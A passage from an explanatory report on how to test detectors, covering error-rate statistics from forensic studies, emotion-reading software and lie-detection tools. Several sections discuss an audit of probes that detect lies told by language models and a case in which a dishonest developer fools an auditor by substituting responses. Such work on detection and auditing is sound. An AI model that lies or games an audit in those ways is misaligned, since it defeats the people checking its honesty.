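(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

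For small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is close to −*F*, which gives *F* ≈ 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent honest cases with no false alarms. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed if the detector made a few errors.

| Upper bound to be shown | No false alarms | One false alarm | Two false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
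| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A detector's true false-alarm rate must be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. In a test of 30,000 cases, a detector with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will raise three false alarms on average and will raise none only 5 percent of the time. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 will raise none 74 percent of the time. Testers should calculate these chances before they start collecting cases. Cuellar and colleagues found that none of the 28 firearms studies had calculated the sample size it needed.

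The formula requires independent cases. If all 5,000 transcripts from the 128 prompts were honest and the detector flagged none, the upper bound would seem to be 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent. With an effective number of 1,040, it is 3/1,040, or about 0.29 percent. That figure depends on knowing ρ, and a test in which the detector made no errors can't show whether errors tend to occur together. The most cautious approach is to count each prompt once, which gives 3/128, or 2.3 percent.

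Such corrections can be large. In the later study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, the published interval for the false positive rate on cartridge cases went up to 1.57 percent. These comparisons used only 37 guns, and when Cuellar and colleagues allowed for differences between guns, the interval extended to at least 18 percent. With so few guns, the study cannot rule out a rate that high, though it does not show that examiners are wrong that often. The 37 guns make only 18 pairs with no gun in common, and even a perfect score on 18 independent pairs would leave an upper bound of 15 percent. Guns of the same type can also differ widely in difficulty. In a Dutch study that used 38 Glock pistols, the share of definite answers that correctly linked two cartridge cases from the same pistol ranged from 45 percent for one pistol to 100 percent for some others.

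For sensitivity, the lower confidence limit is the important one. A detector that catches all of 60 independent deceptions could still have a true sensitivity as low as 95 percent.

A single score cannot replace the two rates. The audit study's accuracy index reflects only how often lies get higher, more suspicious scores than honest replies. Two detectors can both have an index of 0.98, yet when deception is rare, one would be nearly useless and the other excellent. The first scores 2 percent of honest replies above every lie and the rest below every lie, so it can't catch any lies without also flagging that 2 percent. The second scores 98 percent of lies above every honest reply and the rest below every honest reply, so it can catch 98 percent of lies with no false alarms.

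### Missing answers

Many examiners who sign up for a forensic study never finish it. Khan and Carriquiry calculate that about a third of the examiners who enrolled in the FBI's fingerprint study are missing from its results. In a study of palm prints, 328 examiners enrolled, but only 185 gave a decision on any pair of prints from different people. Those 185 gave decisions on 2,560 of the 4,070 such pairs they received. If examiners skip the problems they would have got wrong, the published error rate is too low.

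The palm-print data provide some evidence of this. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false identifications but were only 18 percent of the active participants. They were also more likely to leave most of the test blank. They made up 14 of the 49 examiners who did so, but only 38 of the 197 for whom there was enough information. This evidence is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories showed a similar pattern, but two other traits associated with errors were not clearly linked to missing answers.

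Khan and Carriquiry also simulated a firearms study to see how much missing answers could matter. Their simulated examiners mostly skipped the comparisons they would have got wrong. The answers they gave produced a false positive rate of 0.7 percent, the same as the FBI and the Ames Laboratory had published for bullets, but the rate over all comparisons was 3.6 percent. The simulation shows that readers can't tell a good result from a misleading one when researchers publish only totals. It does not describe what happened in the real study, because data the FBI later released show that every false positive there came from an examiner with no missing answers.

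AI detectors also fail to give a result in some cases. A face may be out of the frame, a recording may be too noisy, or a language model may return a refusal. Developers who leave these cases out of the error rate may be leaving out the hardest ones.

### When the detector gives no verdict

Most firearms studies count "inconclusive" as a correct answer or, like PCAST, leave it out. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic tests calls discarding unclear results inappropriate. It describes calculating the error rates twice, once counting all unclear results as positive and once counting them all as negative.

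Cuellar and colleagues did this with the cartridge-case data from the later FBI and Ames study. The false positive rate was 0.92 percent when they counted inconclusive answers as eliminations, and 51.4 percent when they counted them as identifications. The share of matching pairs that examiners missed ranged from 1.76 to 25.6 percent. These ranges are wide because examiners often gave inconclusive answers.

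An examiner who can decline difficult comparisons will seem more accurate on the rest. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) illustrates this with a mathematical model of an examiner, whose average error rate more than doubles once the "inconclusive" zone is included. Albright would make examiners choose between identification and elimination every time and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale, so that testers could measure accuracy at each level of confidence. Some object that a forced choice is unrealistic because examiners are allowed to abstain in real cases. This is less of a problem for software, which often calculates a score before withholding a verdict, so testers can record both the score and the abstention.

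An abstention may itself be evidence. Nott reports in *Study Raises Alarms About Inaccuracies and Bias in Gun Forensics Reporting* that Gary Wells and Andrew Smith of Iowa State University examined nearly 2,000 cartridge-case comparisons. They found that examiners had answered "inconclusive" for 32 percent of pairs from different guns but only 1 percent of pairs from the same gun. In that dataset, an inconclusive answer multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 32. A jury that treated that answer as neutral would miss evidence in the defendant's favour.

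The right way to count an AI detector's abstentions depends on what its users do when it gives no verdict. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 honest travellers, flags 14, clears 686 and gives no verdict on 300. The false positive rate is 2 percent if testers leave out the abstentions (14 of 700) and 1.4 percent if they count them as cleared (14 of 1,000). If guards also stop everyone without a verdict, they stop 314 honest travellers, or 31.4 percent. Testers should choose the counting rule before the test and publish the number of abstentions separately for honest and deceptive cases, so that others can apply a different rule.

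### Repeating the test

Repeatability in PCAST's sense concerns new samples from the same source, so software doesn't meet it just by giving the same score each time it processes the same file, as most software does. Testers need a second recording of the same person making the same true statement, or a fresh reply from the same model to the same prompt. If the detector is a language model that reads transcripts, it may produce different results from an identical transcript, so testers should run it several times.

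Retraining can also change a detector. The audit researchers trained each type of probe from eight random starting points on each of eight random selections of the data, to separate the effect of resources from that of luck. A developer who publishes instructions for training a detector, rather than a finished one, should show that different people who follow them get similar error rates.

PCAST's demands that separate groups replicate the results and that other scientists have the data and software also apply to detectors. Cuellar and colleagues add that automated methods of comparing bullets will be more transparent than examiners only if the code and all the data, including the training data, are public. None of the automated methods in the studies they reviewed met this condition. When Khan and Carriquiry asked for anonymised data from the FBI and Ames study, a researcher at Ames replied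 that the FBI had not given permission to share them. The data released later covered only the questions that examiners had answered.

If test cases are published, developers can train the next version of a detector on them. Testers can therefore release the old cases for others to check and keep a fresh set unpublished for the next test.

### Data and access for a lie-detection audit

The audit study measured how a lie detector's performance depends on the resources available to build it. The researchers varied the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000, the size of the probe, and how much of the language model it could access. The lowest level of access gave the probe only text, the next added word probabilities, and higher levels added internal activations layer by layer, starting near the output.

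With 3,000 transcripts but no internal activations, the average accuracy index was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Adding one layer therefore raised the index more than using thirty times as much data, at least for lies of the kind in the probe's training data. On the Mistral model, however, deeper layers continued to help, and more data could make up for the lack of activations.

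These figures are for building a detector, and proving that it rarely flags an honest model takes far more data. The researchers kept about 30 percent of the statements for testing, or roughly 135 statements and 1,560 transcripts per model. At a ρ of 0.1, those transcripts are equivalent to about 760 independent cases. Even if all of them had been honest and the probe had flagged none, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.4 percent. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about forty times as many independent cases.

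Testers need only the same access as the detector itself. For a probe, that includes the model's internal activations. A company that does not want to share these could run the probe itself and send the testers the scores, but the testers would have to trust that the scores belong to the right replies. The audit researchers studied a related problem with small artificial classifiers, in which a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions could not detect the substitution, and the index stayed at about 0.50 however much data was available. Access to the classifiers' internals made detection possible.

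### Nine criteria for a test

A test that meets the following criteria would measure a detector's accuracy. Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on the intended use and the base rate.

1. The testers fix the detector's version, inputs and threshold before the test begins.
2. The cases resemble those in which people will use the detector, and the results include separate error rates for important groups and kinds of case.
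3. Ground truth comes from evidence that the detector does not use, and nothing else in the input gives the answer away.
4. The test includes many unrelated subjects who did not appear in the training data, and the calculations allow for repeated cases from the same subject.
5. Some of the honest cases resemble the deceptive ones in everything except the deception.
6. The results give the false positive rate with an upper bound and, at the same threshold, the sensitivity with a lower bound.
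7. The testers repeat the test on new samples from the same subjects.
8. At least two separate groups with no stake in the outcome get similar results, and other scientists can examine the data.
9. The testers decide in advance how to count missing cases and abstentions, and report how many there were.

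## Can software read emotion from faces and voices?

Researchers have tested emotion-reading software many times, but usually by comparing its output with the judgments of people who saw or heard the same recordings. Such a test can show whether the software describes an expression as an onlooker would, but not whether it identifies what the person felt, because the onlookers didn't know that.

### How an emotion reader learns and gets its score

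A developer first needs labelled recordings, and one way to get them is to have people pose. The makers of some widely used photograph sets told posers how to move parts of the face, without naming an emotion. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, quote the instructions for disgust, which begin "Wrinkle your nose, let your lips part." They found that two-thirds of face perception studies between 2000 and 2020 used pictures, mostly posed, from four sources.

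Researchers can also collect natural recordings and ask raters to label them. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on a collection of 151,654 podcast clips. Raters had scored each clip for activation (from calm to excited) and valence (from negative to positive).

The developer trains a neural network on the labels and names its output after them, so the output is called "anger" when the network has learned to predict when raters use the word "angry". *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) describes a study in which English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 short video clips. A network trained on their labels then classified faces in more than six million videos from around the world. Nobody could check whether a scowling person in those videos was angry, was concentrating or had gas.

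Developers test the network on labelled recordings held back from training and count how often its output matches the labels. They call the result accuracy, but Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that it measures agreement between people. If an actor poses disgust while feeling bored, the software is scored as correct only if it outputs "disgust".

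How much raters agree depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In a major meta-analysis of emotion recognition, 95 percent of the studies had people choose from a short list of answers. American children given such a list learned to match the made-up word "pax" to a made-up blowfish face about as consistently as they matched real words to supposedly universal expressions. Barrett reports that people also see hunger or concentration in a scowl when they can answer freely.

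### The case for universal expressions

Raters' labels would be a good proxy for people's feelings if each feeling had its own facial expression. The best-known theory of this kind, developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a few basic emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems, each with its own function, bodily changes and facial signal. According to van Heijst and colleagues (2023), theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust.

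The main evidence is that people in distant places read the same faces in the same way. In the meta-analysis, participants in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time, and participants in cultures less like the United States chose it 72 percent of the time. Ekman also asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in various stories. American students, choosing from six emotions, identified the intended one for 73 percent of the happy poses, 68 percent of the sad, 51 percent of the angry and 46 percent of the disgusted. They did no better than chance on surprise and fear.

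The theory doesn't require every angry person to scowl. Ekman argued that "display rules" lead people to hide or change their expressions in company, and later versions give each emotion a family of expressions around a typical one. A reply to Barrett on the website of the Paul Ekman Group stresses that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, discuss a revised theory that adds voice, gaze, posture and touch. If they are right, a face alone is an imperfect clue, but software that combined several signals might do well. (Ekman's further claim that split-second "micro expressions" betray hidden feelings, which Glover (2026) disputes in *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, has mostly interested people who want to catch liars.)

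Agreement is weaker when people from remote communities choose their own words. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, showed six posed faces to Hadza people in Tanzania. For the scowl, 65 percent gave their word for anger, but that word was also the most characteristic label for the wrinkled nose. For four of the six faces, participants gave the expected label no more often than chance.

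### How often angry people scowl

All these experiments test how people read faces. For software meant to detect emotion, how faces move when people feel an emotion matters more. Barrett and colleagues reviewed that evidence for six emotions, relying partly on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In the meta-analysis, the predicted expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion.

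Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, that angry people scowl about 25 percent of the time. A later essay, which Pocket republished as *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives a figure of about 35 percent, including partial scowls. At either rate, software that looked only for scowls would miss most anger.

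Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a scowl means something else, because most published studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion. But people can, for example, deliberately produce the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which is supposed to be the sign of real happiness. Only eight of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

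The false positive rate is missing. Suppose one person in ten is angry and 25 percent of angry people scowl. If 1 percent of people who aren't angry also scowl, 74 percent of scowling people are angry, but if 10 percent do, only 22 percent are.

Even professional actors don't reliably make the expected faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau and colleagues (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency and distinctiveness.

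### Two readings of the same numbers

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated the meta-analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* The average effect was 0.13 when they counted only full expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions.

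Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) took the opposite view in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also thought it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had included studies such as those that compare the same person at different moments.

This is a fair defence of the theory, since a link that strong is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't help a buyer of software much. As a rough guide, if half the people in a test are angry and half of everyone tested scowls, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65 percent of the angry people scowl and 35 percent of the others do. *S*/*F* is then about 1.9. If only one person in ten is angry, a scowl would raise the chance of anger from 10 to 17 percent.

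An early experiment by Ekman and a colleague gave a similar ratio. *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, an essay in Emotion Researcher that is critical of the theory, reports that people watching a disgusting film showed an expression of disgust with a probability of 0.50 at moments when they said they felt disgust, and 0.30 at other moments. The result did not recur with a second film.

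*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest recent evidence for a link between facial expressions and feelings. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos and asked the viewers what they felt. Their models used the average facial reaction to a video to predict the average reported feeling, and the predictions correlated strongly with the reports (0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan). Facial reactions predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling, many more than Ekman's original theory covers.

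Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. Each video had about 19 English-language viewers, and averaging across them removes much of the variation between individuals. A film studio might therefore use the method to learn which scenes amuse an audience, but it would learn far less about any one viewer. Participants were also told, "Use your face expressively", after some people in pilot studies said they had suppressed their reactions. People at work or in a police interview may well suppress theirs too.

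### Software against the speaker's own report

El-Tawil and colleagues tested the substitution of raters for feelings directly. They trained models on raters' labels and compared the output first with observers' ratings of new recordings and then with the speakers' own ratings of how they had felt. They used the concordance correlation coefficient, which for predictions *x* and labels *y* is

CCC = 2 cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²).

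It equals 1 if every prediction matches its label exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

One set of recordings, MuSE, contains unscripted monologues, and the speakers rated their feelings straight after each one. The other, IEMOCAP, contains acted conversations.

| Recordings | Scale | Model's input | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
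|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE | Activation | Voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE | Valence | Voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| MuSE | Valence | Transcript | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP | Activation | Voice | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP | Valence | Voice | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On the monologues, the voice model's output matched observers' impressions of how excited a speaker was fairly well, but it was almost unrelated to how excited the speaker reported being. A network that imitated the observers perfectly would also have failed, because their own ratings of activation had a coefficient of −0.04 with the speakers'. Part of the gap could come from timing, since observers rated segments of about 12 seconds and speakers rated whole monologues of about two minutes, but averaging the model's output over the segments did not help.

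The IEMOCAP results look much better, but those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings. They may have judged their expressions as an observer would instead of remembering how they felt. When the researchers trained the voice model further on these self-ratings, its agreement with the MuSE speakers on valence dropped from 0.26 to 0.04.

The models did well on some of the monologues. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for how much the content mattered personally to the speaker. The scores for its valence predictions reached 0.8 at level 5 but were close to zero at levels 1 and 2. Since the model worked from transcripts, this is a success at understanding what people said. The ratings are rough, because the researchers checked only a tenth of them, and only for obvious errors.

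Studies of written messages fit this explanation. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that writers of posts said they felt with the labels that other people and language models gave. The labels were nearly perfect when the writer stated the emotion and often wrong when the text gave few clues. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) examined customer-service chats and found agreement of 0.21 between customers and outside annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

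### Multimodal models and earlier products

Developers now also use multimodal language models, which take in video and sound as well as text. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that general-purpose models perform worse than specialised ones. Emotion-LLaMA, a model adapted for emotion, correctly labelled 59 percent of clips in the DFEW benchmark without training on it, and 77 percent after. Even after training, it recognised one of the seven categories only 3 percent of the time, but that category is so rare that this had little effect on the overall figure.

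The correct answers on DFEW are raters' labels for film clips, so a stronger model could score higher without identifying what people feel any more accurately. *MME-Emotion* (2025), a newer benchmark, uses an automated system to grade models' answers. Human experts have validated the grading, but that doesn't establish what the people in the videos felt. Agreement between two products is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they may have learned from similar raters and share their mistakes.

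Companies made bolder claims about older products. Microsoft's website once described the emotions its software detected as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in 2021 that it no longer analysed applicants' faces.

At that time, software could not reliably do even the first step, measuring facial movements, outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues report that software matched expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 contest with everyday images, accuracy fell below 83 percent.

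### Whose face, and whose reading of it

Even the modest claim that software labels expressions the way people do depends on which people are meant. Many Western raters see fear in a wide-eyed, gasping face, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see anger and a threat. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differ in intensity between Japan and the West even when they go with similar feelings. A threshold set on American faces could therefore produce different error rates in Japan.

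Race can affect the output too. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through Microsoft's software and a Chinese product, Face++. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. Face++ tended to report anger, while Microsoft's software tended to report contempt. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players, though the study did not establish what the players felt.

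Some disabilities can stop a person's feelings from showing on their face. Dawel and colleagues describe patients with a form of facial paralysis who can smile on purpose but don't smile when something pleases them, and others with the reverse condition. Software that treats a missing smile as a lack of pleasure will be wrong about the first group, even if it measures their faces accurately. El-Tawil and colleagues don't report separate results by race, age or disability.

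### The verdict under the nine criteria

Software could meet the criteria if it claims only to label expressions the way people would. Raters are the right source of ground truth for that claim (criterion 3), if they are a fresh panel from the population the developer names. Scores such as 0.65 for activation on podcasts show that models can learn to label as raters do, and the drop to 0.48 on MuSE shows why the test recordings must resemble those in use (criterion 2). A developer would still have to set a fixed threshold and report both error rates (criteria 1 and 6), because a concordance coefficient provides neither. This kind of validity is enough for an animator who wants a cartoon face to look sad to an audience.

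The claim that software can tell what someone feels currently has no foundational validity. Most tests fail criterion 3 because their ground truth comes from onlookers' judgments. The MuSE test meets that criterion, but its voice model failed on activation and was weak on valence. The test also lacks a false positive rate and a matched group of calm people who merely sound excited (criteria 5 and 6). Its margins of error come from repeated training or repeated runs of the same models, so they don't show how much results would vary with other speakers (criterion 4). The language model Qwen3-32B gave invalid output on at least 15 of the 273 monologues, and the researchers left its score blank (criterion 9).

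By PCAST's standard, then, an "angry" reading of someone's face or voice has no value as evidence that the person is angry. An employer who used it to judge staff, which EU law now mostly forbids, would be relying on software's imitation of an onlooker's guess.

### A study that could test the stronger claim

To test whether software can detect what people feel, researchers would need to record a sample of the population it will be used on, in ordinary life. A phone could ask each person at random moments what they feel and how strongly. The software, with its threshold already fixed, would then score the recording from the few seconds before each question. The sample should include people who are concentrating, in pain or smiling out of politeness, as well as people who feel strongly but hide it.

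If people are angry at 5 percent of such moments, testers would need about 1,200 people, with one moment each, to get 60 cases of anger. By PCAST's convention, they could report a sensitivity of at least 95 percent if the software detected all 60, and a false positive rate of at most about 0.26 percent if it raised no false alarms among the other 1,140 people. They would need a similar number of people from each group whose error rates they wanted to report separately.

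They should also check that the software is more accurate than a guess based on the situation alone, such as guessing that someone who has been on hold for an hour is annoyed.

Self-reports are imperfect, since some people can't put their feelings into words and others give the polite answer. But Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity that reliably identifies an emotion, so there is no better standard. A developer who rejects self-reports as too unreliable has no other way to show that the software is right.

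## Can software tell when people lie or mean harm?

People are poor at spotting lies by watching and listening. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a review covering 24,483 judges, found that they classified 54 percent of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50. They recognised 47 percent of lies and wrongly doubted 39 percent of true statements, so they were about 1.2 times as likely to doubt a lie as a true statement (*S*/*F*). If half of all statements are lies, an unaided judge's accusation raises the probability that a statement is a lie only from 50 to 55 percent. Software can therefore beat people and still be of little use.

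### The polygraph's record

The polygraph is a harder benchmark to beat. The National Research Council found 52 sets of laboratory results from polygraph tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, covering 3,099 examinations. The median score was 0.86 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is chance, which does not mean that 86% of verdicts were correct.

In studies where the test wrongly flagged roughly 10 percent of truthful people, it caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars. Failing the test therefore raised the odds that a person was lying by a factor of 4 to 10, depending on the study. The council could explain little of this variation, and the test was no more accurate in newer studies than in older ones.

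The council concluded that the polygraph can detect lies about specific incidents "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when people have no training in beating it. The evidence for screening staff was much weaker and came from four simulations and one flawed field study. Screening questions are also vaguer. Someone asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know what counts, and so may not know whether "no" is a lie. The council therefore thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate in screening. Its example of 10,000 employees also showed that most of the people flagged by even an accurate screening test would be innocent.

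Polygraph supporters claim that the usual technique, which compares reactions to different questions, is at least 90 percent accurate. But *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the later research and found that the quality of studies had changed little and that the technique's error rate was still unknown.

### Why the right answers are hard to get

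In a laboratory, researchers know who lied because they gave the instructions. But a student who fails a mock-crime test usually loses at most a small bonus, and it is unclear how such low stakes affect accuracy. Liars with more to lose may react more strongly and be easier to catch, but innocent people who fear a false accusation may react more strongly too. Of the laboratory studies the council reviewed, only one had stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to help answer the question.

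Field studies have real stakes, but researchers often have to rely on confessions to learn who lied. Suppose police test 100 guilty suspects, and 60 fail. Interrogators press those 60, and 30 confess. The 40 who passed are not pressed, and none confess. A researcher who includes only cases confirmed by confession will find 30 guilty people, all of whom failed, and report a sensitivity of 100 percent when the true figure is 60 percent.

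False positives can disappear in the same way. An innocent suspect may be cleared only when someone else confesses, and police who trust a failed test may stop looking for anyone else. The council's seven field datasets had a median accuracy index of 0.89, slightly higher than in laboratory studies, but it believed that both overstated the polygraph's accuracy in practice.

MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes how a failed polygraph test can harm an innocent person. Emmanuel Mervilus, accused of a robbery in New Jersey in 2006, offered to take a polygraph test. His mother died days before the test, and he failed it. The police lieutenant who gave the test told the jury that he had never seen someone show signs of deception and later turn out to be truthful. Mervilus served more than three years before an appeals court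 vacated his conviction, and a second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes. Like the FBI's claim of one error in 11 million fingerprint cases, the lieutenant's claim counts only mistakes that came to light.

### Voice stress analysis

*Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) is one of the few studies to test lie detection software on real arrestees and independently check their answers. It tested two programs that police departments had bought, CVSA and LVA, which look for changes in the voice that are supposed to come from the stress of lying. The researchers asked 319 recently arrested men in an Oklahoma jail whether they had used any of five drugs, then compared their answers with urine tests.

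On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15 percent of lies and 8.5 percent of truthful answers. They classified about 85 percent of answers correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would have scored higher because most of the answers were true. Balanced accuracy was about 0.53. The averages are rough because very few men lied about some of the drugs.

The programs' makers might have blamed inexperienced users, so the researchers also sent the recordings to examiners certified by the two companies. With all five drugs combined, these experts flagged lies less often than truthful answers. The LVA experts flagged 4 percent of lies and 7 percent of truthful answers, while the CVSA expert flagged 19 percent of lies and 27 percent of truthful answers. The CVSA expert also gave no verdict on about half the recordings, citing problems with the sound.

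The software may still have made people more honest. Interviewers told men in a jail that a computer program would detect deceptive answers. Among those whose urine showed drug use, 14 percent denied using any drug, compared with 40 percent in an earlier survey at the same jail. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) attributes the difference to the "bogus pipeline" effect, in which people answer more truthfully if they think someone can check. This effect would not require the software to work. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier survey was longer and involved different people.

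The Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth* reports that JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, called voice stress analysis "useless" in 2008. The panel said a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be much cheaper and could also persuade people that a lie detector was present.

### EyeDetect and the eyes

EyeDetect, a product of the Utah company Converus, has a better record in the laboratory. In a test lasting about 40 minutes, a person reads true-or-false statements on a screen and answers as quickly as possible while a camera follows their eyes. Its developers assume that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that this effort affects the pupils, eye movements and response times. The average change in pupil size was less than a tenth of a millimetre in one experiment.

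Some of the statements are neutral, and the rest concern two possible offences, such as taking $20 from a purse and stealing an exam. If someone reacts more strongly to the statements about the money than to those about the exam, the software classifies them as lying about the money. If the reactions are similar, it classifies the person as truthful about both. In the mock crimes, guilty participants committed only one of the two offences, so the experiments don't show whether the software would catch someone who lied about both.

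Kircher and Raskin (2016) summarised the evidence in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* and disclosed their financial interest in Converus. In mock-crime experiments that followed the standard procedure, the test correctly classified 82 percent of guilty and 84 percent of innocent people whose data had not been used to develop the scoring formula. Its *S*/*F* is therefore about 5, far higher than that of an unaided judge.

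It did much worse on National Security Agency employees who answered questions about minor security violations. In the second of two studies there, it caught half of the 34 guilty employees and wrongly flagged 5 of the 26 innocent ones. Kircher and Raskin point out that the employees had no incentive to pass and that the researchers had to rely on the employees' own accounts of what they had done. Those are fair explanations, but they also mean the method's accuracy may depend heavily on the setting.

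A field study in Mexico seemed more encouraging. The tool correctly classified 84.5 percent of deceptive job applicants and 87.8 percent of truthful ones. The deceptive group was 71 people who had denied using drugs and then admitted it in a polygraph test, which leaves out anyone who lied successfully to both the tool and the polygraph. For the truthful group, the researchers asked 83 other applicants about espionage and sabotage and assumed that they all answered honestly, because spies and saboteurs are rare.

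That assumption is reasonable, but it means that the two groups answered different questions. A formula could have told the groups apart by responding to some difference between the drug questions and the spying questions. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed people who answered the drug questions truthfully, as confirmed by a hair or urine test. Kircher and Raskin raise a different concern, that choosing the eye measurements using the whole sample may have made their results look too good.

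They also report that the method failed with poor readers in unpublished pilot research, that nobody had studied ways of beating it, and that most of the research came from one laboratory. Charles Honts, a psychologist on Converus's own advisory board, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until others had replicated the results. The company later told The Intercept that a study of more than 300 people had found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. Leonetti warns in *Abracadabra, Hocus Pocus, Same Song, Different Chorus* that such tests will be inaccurate for people whose pupils behave unusually.

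Other laboratories have begun to study the eyes, though usually with different methods. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues looked for signs that people recognized details of a crime, as in the guilty-knowledge test that Lykken supported (*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, 2026). Twenty participants broke into a lecturer's office and copied exam questions, while 19 others knew nothing about it. Eye tracking classified 94.9 percent correctly and the polygraph 88.2 percent.

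Eye tracking was wrong about 2 of 39 people. The polygraph was wrong about 4 of 34, and the examiner could not reach a conclusion on the other five. If those five count as failures, the polygraph's accuracy drops to 77 percent. The study is small, and it tests whether someone recognises a stolen object, a method that is of no use in screening staff for unknown offences.

The type of lie may also matter. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* cites evidence that people move their eyes differently when they hide which card they chose than when they pretend to have chosen another. A detector trained on one type of lie could miss the other.

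### Intent to do harm

A lie about the past can sometimes be checked against a record, but a hostile plan may leave none. Transportation Security Administration officers at American airports have watched passengers for behaviour thought to reveal stress, fear or deception, and selected some for extra screening. Because almost every passenger is harmless, the false positive rate of such a programme is roughly the share of passengers selected. If officers select 1 percent, the false positive rate is about 1 percent.

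Sensitivity is hard to measure because testers would need a group of passengers who really were planning an attack. Actors carrying a fake bomb are a poor substitute because they know that nothing will happen. Arrests are a poor substitute too, because a passenger with drugs or a forged passport has something to hide but may not intend to hurt anyone. To interpret arrests at all, testers would have to search a random sample of passengers for comparison. If officers found drugs on 1 percent of the people they picked out and on 1 percent of the random sample, their observations would have been no better than random selection, even for finding drugs.

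According to the Federation of American Scientists, the JASON panel reported in 2008 that it had found no scientific evidence that anyone could detect people's intentions or predict what they would do. It added that people from different cultures express intent in different ways, and that detecting it was not feasible even within one culture. The US Department of Homeland Security was then developing Future Attribute Screening Technology, which was supposed to detect criminal tendencies from eye and body movements. An early version had people stand on a balance board made for a video game. Researchers told MIT Technology Review that the project made little progress, partly because officials disagreed about Ekman's theory of micro-expressions, and the department ended it in 2011.

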